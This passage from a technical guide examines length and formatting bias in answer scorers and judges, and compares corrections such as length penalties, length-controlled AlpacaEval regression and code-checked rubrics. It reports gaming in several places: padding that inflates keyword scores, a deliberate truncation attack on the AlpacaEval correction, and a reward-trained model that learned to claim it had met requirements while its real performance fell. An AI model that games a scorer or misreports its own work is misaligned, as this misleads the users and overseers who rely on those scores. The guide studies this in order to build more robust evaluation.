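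Targeted edits provide stronger evidence. Deleting the reasons from an answer should lower its depth score but not its actionability score, while turning instructions into general remarks should lower only actionability. In mycontext's tool, deleting a single "15%" could lower both scores.

### Pairs in which the shorter answer is better

If the better answer is nearly always the longer one, a scorer can do well by rewarding length instead of quality. The developer therefore needs pairs in which the better answer is shorter. Such pairs can be rare in existing data. In the legal tasks of *JudgmentBench*, the higher-quality output was shorter in only about 11 of 1,530 comparisons.

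The *JudgmentBench* team created more by reversing the lengths. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the original outputs to three standards, which the team labelled excellent, good and intermediate. The team kept each excellent output and had the same model rewrite the weaker one at a new length:

$$T = 2w_E - w_B$$

Here *w<sub>E</sub>* is the number of words in the excellent output and *w<sub>B</sub>* the number in the original weaker one. If the excellent output had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new version of the weaker output would have about 1,400. The gap would still be 400 words, but the weaker output would now be longer. The team accepted a new version if it was within 5% of the target and longer than the excellent output.

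Twelve of the original lawyers then judged the new pairs. The table shows how often they preferred the excellent output.

| Excellent output against | Judgements | Original lengths | Reversed lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| Both combined | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

To estimate how much of the original preference was associated with length, the team used a simple model. *L* is the part associated with length, and *Q* is the part associated with everything else. Originally, length helped the excellent output, so its lead over an even split was *Q* + *L*. After the reversal, length counted against it, so the lead became *Q* − *L*:

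$$Q + L = 20.3, \qquad Q - L = -6.3$$

This gives about 13.3 percentage points for *L* and 7.0 for *Q*, so about 66% of the original lead was associated with length (95% confidence interval roughly 43% to 94%). The model also assumes that being longer helps an output as much as being shorter hurts it.

The 66% is not necessarily bias. A model that writes another 800 words may add useful analysis, so some of the lawyers' change of mind may have been justified.

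The size of the length gap seemed to matter little. In the original pairs, the lawyers chose the higher-quality output 64.0% of the time when the gap was smallest (3 to 337 words) and 65.7% when it was largest (962 to 3,171 words). This is consistent with people noticing which output is longer but paying little attention to how much longer. A larger gap would have more effect on a raw keyword count.

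A developer can apply the same calculation to a scorer. Suppose the scorer chooses the better answer in 85% of ordinary pairs and 25% of reversed ones. *L* is half the difference, or 30 points, and *Q* is 5 points, so the scorer would depend mostly on length even though it does well on ordinary pairs.

You can sometimes make reversed pairs without a model and a team of lawyers. Replacing "white vinegar" with "cooking oil" in the long kettle answer makes it clearly worse than the short one, but it still scores 20 to the short answer's 6. The complete and cut-off answers in Soumik's test of LLM judges wouldn't work as reversed pairs, because the complete answer was always longer.

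#### Holding length constant

Another option is to make all the answers about the same length and see whether the ranking changes. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried this with six methods of producing creative text in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*. Three methods used a single answer, a self-revised answer or a choice between independent answers. In the other three, several copies of a model read and revised each other's work. An LLM judge scored the results.

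When the team constrained the length of the outputs, the new rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.96 with the originals, where 1 means an identical order. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of six methods gives 0.94, so the order hardly changed. Differences in length therefore can't explain most of the ranking.

But this ranking was fairly easy to preserve. In the main results for Qwen3-8B, the debate methods won 44–66% of their comparisons and the other methods won 4–29%. A length bonus could have made those gaps larger or smaller without changing the order. A developer who needs to know how many points length adds should compare the scores as well as the ranks. Limiting length can also affect quality, because a model may drop useful material to fit.

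### Human labels that favour length

Several of these tests use human choices to measure quality, but people may share the scorer's bias toward length. The developer should therefore first count how often people chose the longer answer.

The effect of length can be small. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the chosen responses were slightly longer on average, but length alone couldn't distinguish them from the rejected ones. The problem was more serious in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of pairwise preferences between clinical responses. The preferred responses were systematically longer, and preference was negatively associated with safety-critical qualities. A developer with data like that should have experts check the answers for errors instead of trying to match the preferences.

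*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* analysed 29,347 responses rated by 1,396 people. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. This suggests that choosing a longer answer can reflect a real preference rather than a mistake. However, the median response had only 57 words, and someone who wants a longer answer than that may not want one of 2,000 words.

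Human labels also contain noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. This limits how well any scorer can do. Suppose each choice matches a person's stable preference with probability *a*, independently of the other choice. The two choices then agree with probability

$$a^2 + (1 - a)^2$$

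which equals 0.68 when *a* is 0.8. Even a perfect scorer would match only 80% of single choices under these assumptions. The estimate is rough because the sample was small and some pairs are harder to judge than others, but it shows why 100% may not be a realistic target.

The judgements were noisiest when people had called one response only "slightly better", so the researchers tested models only on the "much better" judgements. This makes the labels more reliable but the test easier, because pairs with an obvious winner are usually easier for a scorer too.

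### How many answers to use

For a scorer with 70% preference accuracy, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points with 100 independent pairs, 5 with 300 and 3 with 1,000. For a partial correlation of 0.12, the 95% interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.31 with 100 answers, so the developer can't tell whether any relationship remains. With 1,000 answers, it runs from about 0.06 to 0.18.

Walsh and Ivan ran simulations before their perturbation tests and found that they needed at least 500 responses to estimate Cohen's *d* with a 95% interval narrower than 0.2. They also selected responses from across the score range, which matters for keyword scorers because an answer that already has the maximum score can't gain points from padding. Rescoring with a keyword program costs almost nothing, so the main expense is having people check the edits.

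These sample sizes assume that the answers are independent, which is often untrue. The 300 judgements of reversed pairs in *JudgmentBench* came from only 12 lawyers, and the interval for the fall in preference, 11.3 to 41.1 percentage points, is about twice as wide as it would be if the judgements were independent. Lin's 3,456 grades covered only 24 questions, so another thousand grades of the same answers would add little.

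Adding questions is usually better than collecting more responses to the same ones. To estimate uncertainty, the developer can repeatedly draw random samples of whole questions, with all their responses, and recalculate the result each time. Tiwari sampled individual responses instead, although each question had three. If responses to the same question tend to get similar scores, this method makes the intervals too narrow.

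A developer who changes the word lists after a failed test also needs fresh answers to test the new version, because the changes may fix only the examples the developer has already seen. The simplest solution is to set aside half of the questions at the start and use them only once the scorer is final.

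## Ways to correct for length and formatting, and what each costs

A developer whose scorer fails these tests can change how it counts hits, adjust the finished score for length, or rewrite the criteria. All of these repairs can lower the scores of good long answers, and some raise the scores of answers just for being short.

Dividing the score by length is the most obvious correction and one of the worst. If the kettle scorer divided its total by the number of words, the padded 95-word answer would still score higher than the useful 41-word answer, with 20/95, or 0.21 points per word, against 6/41, or 0.15. The answer "Use vinegar." would beat both, because its 5 points for commitment divided by two words give 2.5 points per word. A minimum length would rule that answer out, but the shortest permitted answers would keep an advantage.

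### Less credit for repeats

A gentler change is to make each repeated hit worth less than the one before. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MDEval*, a benchmark of how well models format their answers, describe a rule of this kind for headings, lists and other markup. If an element has weight *w* and occurs *N* times, it earns

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma^{\,i-1} w = w\,\frac{1-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma}$$

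where γ is 0.5. Headings, lists, bold type, code and formulas have a weight of 10, and everything else has a weight of 5. Three headings therefore earn 10 + 5 + 2.5 = 17.5 points, and no number of headings can earn more than 20. A plain count would give 400 points for forty headings.

The paper uses the rule as a baseline, not as the benchmark's own score. When human experts preferred one of two answers, the rule picked the same one 83.4% of the time, compared with 73.8% for GPT-4o as a judge and 84.1% for the benchmark's own method. With ties included, the rule's agreement with the experts was 62.1%, slightly below GPT-4o's 65.4%. Chen and colleagues don't report results for the same count without the decay, so we can't tell from these figures how much the decay helped.

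The decay stops a writer from collecting points by repeating one element, but it still rewards using one of each. A heading, a list, a bold phrase, a code block and a formula together earn 50 points. Word lists have the same problem. The long kettle answer uses "however", "furthermore", "because" and "therefore" once each, so halving the value of a word each time it is repeated leaves the answer's depth score at 4. Halving the value with each hit on the list, whichever word it is, lowers the score to 1.875, which is still higher than the short answer's 1.

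### An allowance for each fact

Another approach lets an answer grow as long as its content grows too. The question-answering track at TREC, a series of public evaluations of search systems, allowed 100 characters for each matched fact, and precision fell only beyond that allowance. With *n* matched facts and *L* characters, a formula for such a rule is

$$P = \min\left(1,\ \frac{100\,n}{L}\right)$$

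Both kettle answers contain four useful facts (the mixture, the 30-minute wait, the emptying and the rinsing), so each has an allowance of 400 characters. The short answer has about 225 characters and gets full precision, while the long one has about 530 and gets 0.75. If the extra text had contained two more useful facts, the long answer's allowance would have been 600 characters and it would also have gotten full precision.

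Precision alone would favour an answer that gives one fact in 20 characters, so the scorer must also measure how many required facts the answer covers. Deciding when a fact is present is harder. If any keyword match counts as a fact, a string of ten keywords gets an allowance of 1,000 characters, which the writer can fill with padding. A flat allowance of 100 characters per fact also suits a name or a date better than a warning about a drug interaction.

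### A fixed price per character

HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's benchmark of 525 tasks from clinicians' conversations, subtracts points for length after grading. According to Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, the deduction is 2.94 × 10<sup>−5</sup> for each character beyond 2,000:

$$S' = S - 2.94 \times 10^{-5} \times \max(L - 2000,\ 0)$$

On a scale from 0 to 1, a 5,000-character answer loses about 0.09. Once an answer passes 2,000 characters, meeting another criterion worth 5% of the points raises its score only if doing so takes fewer than about 1,700 characters.

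Developers can also use a published length penalty to decide how long answers should be. Cruz and Rey-Blanco, who built a medical question-answering system at the company TietAI, instructed it to write 2,000 to 3,000 characters and added a final step that trimmed answers to 3,000. The instructions were to cut wordiness but keep doses, thresholds and warning signs. The average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, and the score from OpenAI's grader, GPT-5.4, rose from 0.6166 to 0.6272.

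That rise doesn't necessarily mean that the answers improved. At those average lengths, the penalty falls by 0.047, from about 0.070 to 0.023, yet the score rose by only 0.011. If the reported scores include the penalty and most answers were close to the average length, the points for content fell by roughly 0.036. A second grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also scored the shorter answers lower, at 0.6585 against 0.6771. (A footnote in the paper reverses these two figures, but the results table and discussion give 0.6585 for the shorter answers.) Each score has a standard error of about 0.02, so neither change is certain.

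The rule doesn't reward cutting an answer below 2,000 characters, which is probably wise. In the same system's results, answers under 2,000 characters had the lowest average score, 0.47, which Cruz and Rey-Blanco attribute to missing details. Answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 0.71. These groups contain answers to different questions, so the averages don't establish a best length.

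### A price estimated from an experiment

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* derived its penalty from the answers that two models gave to concise, default and detailed prompts. For each model and type of scenario, the researchers fitted a straight line to the three average lengths and scores. The slope of the line is the gain in score per character:

| Model | Standardised scenarios | Real laboratory reports |
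|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.93 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 5.18 × 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 4.20 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 5.71 × 10<sup>−5</sup> |

The four slopes average 5.75 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, or about 0.058 per 1,000 characters. This is nearly twice the HealthBench Professional rate, but the two aren't directly comparable because the clinical benchmark is in Chinese, which fits more content into each character.

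The adjusted score is

$$S_{\text{adj}} = \max\bigl(0,\ S - \beta\,(L - L_0)\bigr)$$

where β is the average slope. *L*<sub>0</sub> is the median length of ordinary answers from the ten models in the study, which was 1,151 characters for the standardised scenarios and 1,730 for the laboratory reports. An answer with a safety-critical error gets zero whatever its length.

Unlike the HealthBench Professional rule, this formula adds points to short answers. A blank reply to a laboratory report would score 1,730 × 5.75 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, or about 0.10, unless the grader treated an omission as a safety error. The weakest model averaged only 0.18 on those reports before the adjustment. A developer who uses the formula can avoid this by never letting the adjustment raise a score.

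The adjustment left the ranking of the ten models unchanged on laboratory reports. On standardised scenarios, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro fell from 0.453 to 0.407 and lost second place to Kimi-K3, which rose from 0.442 to 0.456. The new order isn't clearly fairer, because the adjustment also removes points that detailed answers earned by covering more. The researchers also applied an average slope from two models to all ten, although the highest slope is almost twice the lowest. They call the result a sensitivity analysis, meaning a check on how far the ranking depends on length, and say that it does not remove the influence of length.

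### The regression behind length-controlled AlpacaEval

The clinical researchers drew partly on a 2024 correction to AlpacaEval. This ranking compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, and reports how often an LLM judge prefers the model's answer. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked what that win rate would be if the two answers had the same length.

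They used logistic regression, which turns a sum of terms into a probability between 0 and 1. For model *m*, baseline *b* and instruction *x*, with answers *z<sub>m</sub>* and *z<sub>b</sub>*, the probability that the judge prefers the model is

$$\text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}(\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b))}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

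- θ<sub>*m*</sub> − θ<sub>*b*</sub> is the general difference in quality between the model and the baseline.
- φ is the strength of the length effect. The formula divides the difference in length by its standard deviation, and the tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so extra text matters less once an answer is already much longer.
- γ<sub>*x*</sub> is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and the ψ terms allow models to respond to that difficulty differently.

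After fitting the terms, Dubois and colleagues set the length difference to zero, which removes the length term, and average the remaining predictions over all the instructions. Suppose the quality term is −0.2, the instruction term is zero, φ is 0.8 and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The predicted win rate is 60% with the length term and 45% without it, so the model goes from apparently better than the baseline to slightly worse.

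The correction made the ranking much harder to influence by asking for longer answers. When the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo for concise or very detailed answers, its win rate against its own normal answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it.

The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between answers from two anonymous models, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, although the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). The improvement suggests that the judge had favoured long answers more than the voters did. The corrected ranking may still have some length bias, because people's votes can favour length too.

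#### Where the regression fails

Dubois and colleagues tested the method against a deliberate attack. They cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to shortness and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. The correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a penalty for large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

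They also tried two simpler corrections. One divided the win rate by a smooth function of the average length difference. The other computed separate win rates for answers longer and shorter than the baseline's, then averaged the two with equal weight.

| Method | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation across concise, normal and detailed prompts | Percentage points gained by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
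| No correction | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Regression | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Division by a function of length | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Equal weight for longer and shorter answers | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The regression has another weakness if a model never writes short answers. Suppose all of its answers are three to five standard deviations longer than the baseline's. The tanh function is then practically 1 for every answer, and the regression can't separate a length bonus from higher quality. In the earlier example, the two terms would add up to 0.6, for a win rate of about 65%. Because of the penalty on φ, the regression tends to assign that total to quality, so the corrected rate could stay near 65% when it should be 45%. No calculation can recover how the judge would have treated shorter answers that the model never wrote, so someone has to ask the model for them.

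Regression is also an indirect remedy for a keyword scorer. It corrects a model's average score over many questions, so it can't be used to decide whether a single answer should pass a gate. A developer who can see that a rule gives a point for reaching 40 words can remove the rule instead.

### The length that each correction treats as right

All of these corrections assume some length at which an answer deserves neither a deduction nor a bonus:

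| Correction | Neutral length | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| pfgen-bench's discount | Up to 100 Japanese characters | The answer length that the benchmark requests |
| TREC's allowance | Up to 100 characters per matched fact | The number of required facts in the answer |
| HealthBench Professional's penalty | Up to 2,000 characters | A fixed threshold |
| The clinical benchmark's adjustment | 1,151 or 1,730 characters | The median for the ten models in the study |
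| AlpacaEval's regression | The length of the baseline's answer | GPT-4 Turbo's answer to the same instruction |

A neutral length set at the median of current models' answers can include padding that those models share. If all ten models padded their answers by 30%, the neutral length would rise by 30% and the correction would not penalize the padding. The length of a baseline answer at least varies with the instruction, but it may also be too long or too short.

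A fixed threshold is easier to defend when every task needs an answer of similar length. In HealthBench Professional, a quick question about a dose and a request for a full discharge document get the same 2,000 characters before the penalty starts. A developer can set a separate limit for each type of task, but people must then judge which examples of each type are complete and concise.

### Criteria for what to avoid

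A revised rubric can penalize padding without setting a target length. The medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used in training put about 90% of their weight on whether a response included certain content. With criteria against repetition, irrelevance and false statements, extra text can also lower the score.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a framework for grading with LLM judges, gives such criteria negative weights. It computes a weighted sum like the one in *ExecRubrics*, with penalties left out of the denominator, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. If a rubric contains only penalties, it subtracts them from a starting score of 1, so a blank answer gets full marks, as it does on the kettle scorer's commitment dimension.

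A penalty for verbosity works only if the judge can recognise answers that are too long. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash as a judge on 100 chatbot conversations labelled for length and other qualities. It recognised 70% of the answers labelled too short but only 14% of those labelled too long. A language model wrote both the conversations and the labels, so these rates may not hold for real answers, but they are a reason to test a verbosity criterion before relying on it. Their framework includes no specific correction for verbosity bias.

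Larger penalties can't easily make up for a low detection rate. Suppose padding adds 2 points to an answer's score on average and the judge detects it 14% of the time. The penalty has to exceed 2/0.14, or about 14 points, before padding lowers the average score. A deduction that large would ruin the score of any good answer the judge flagged by mistake.

Code can reliably detect some padding, such as duplicated sentences or an answer over the user's word limit, but it can't detect a sentence that repeats an earlier point in different words.

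The direct way to correct for formatting is to strip markup before scoring and check the layout only if the user asked for one. This removes credit for a decorative bold title, but also for a helpful numbered list that the user didn't request.

### Code for counting and a judge for meaning

Programs and judges make different mistakes, so a developer can give each the criteria it handles best. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes such a system, ReVeR. One model writes the criteria from the user's request, without seeing any answers. A second model grades each answer separately. It can write and run a short program to check word counts, forbidden terms, formats or arithmetic, and it judges relevance or reasoning by reading.

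In one example, the user asked for a college recommendation that contained the letter "p" at least 15 times. One answer had 16 and the other had 13. ReVeR counted the letters with a program and scored the first answer higher in all six runs. Rubric-ARM, which judges the answers without such a program, generated the same criterion but scored the second answer higher every time. The count correctly identified which answer met the letter requirement, but neither answer was useful because neither named a college.

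ReVeR separates hard rules, which an answer either meets or breaks, from principles, which it can satisfy to a degree. With hard-rule results *h<sub>i</sub>* of 0 or 1 and scores *p<sub>j</sub>* from 0 to 100 on *n* principles, the total is

$$S = \sum_i h_i + \frac{1}{101\,n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j$$

The second part is always less than 1, so higher quality cannot make up for even one broken hard rule. If a word limit is a hard rule, an excellent answer that exceeds it by one word scores lower than a dull answer that meets it, provided they do equally well on the other hard rules. This suits a form with a strict character limit, but it is too harsh when a user asks for "about 200 words" and the system turns that into an exact maximum.

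The best version of ReVeR chose the preferred answer in 83.3% of one set of instruction-following pairs, compared with 70.8% for Rubric-ARM, a model twice its size. On a set of ordinary chat pairs, ReVeR was less accurate than Rubric-ARM (85.4% against 89.4%). This pattern would make sense if running code helps mainly with requirements that a program can check. But the systems also differ in their training data and in how they write rubrics, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of running code.

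The difference also affected training when Liu and Wang used the two systems as rewards. After training with Rubric-ARM, a model ended 56 of its 541 answers on an instruction-following test by claiming to have met the requirements, up from 1 before training, but its average score on that test fell from 77.0% to 73.8%. On a benchmark of general requests, its score rose by 9.1 points, but by only 2.5 after a correction for style. Models trained with ReVeR made such claims in at most two answers. Adding a claim to have met a word limit can raise the score given by a judge that only reads the answer, but it can't lower the word count computed by a program.

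Under this division, the kettle scorer would use code to check a requested word limit or numbered list, and a judge to assess breadth, depth and actionability. The developer would lose much of the low cost and repeatability that made a keyword program attractive, and someone would also have to test the judge for length bias.

Developers can also make a rubric worse by tuning it to match preferences. Liu and Wang further trained the model that writes ReVeR's criteria, rewarding it when its rubric led the judge to the preferred answer. Accuracy rose by one percentage point on average. But on instruction-following tasks, the share of hard rules fell from 66.1% to 52.5%, and the new rubrics more often left out explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, in favour of general qualities like accuracy.
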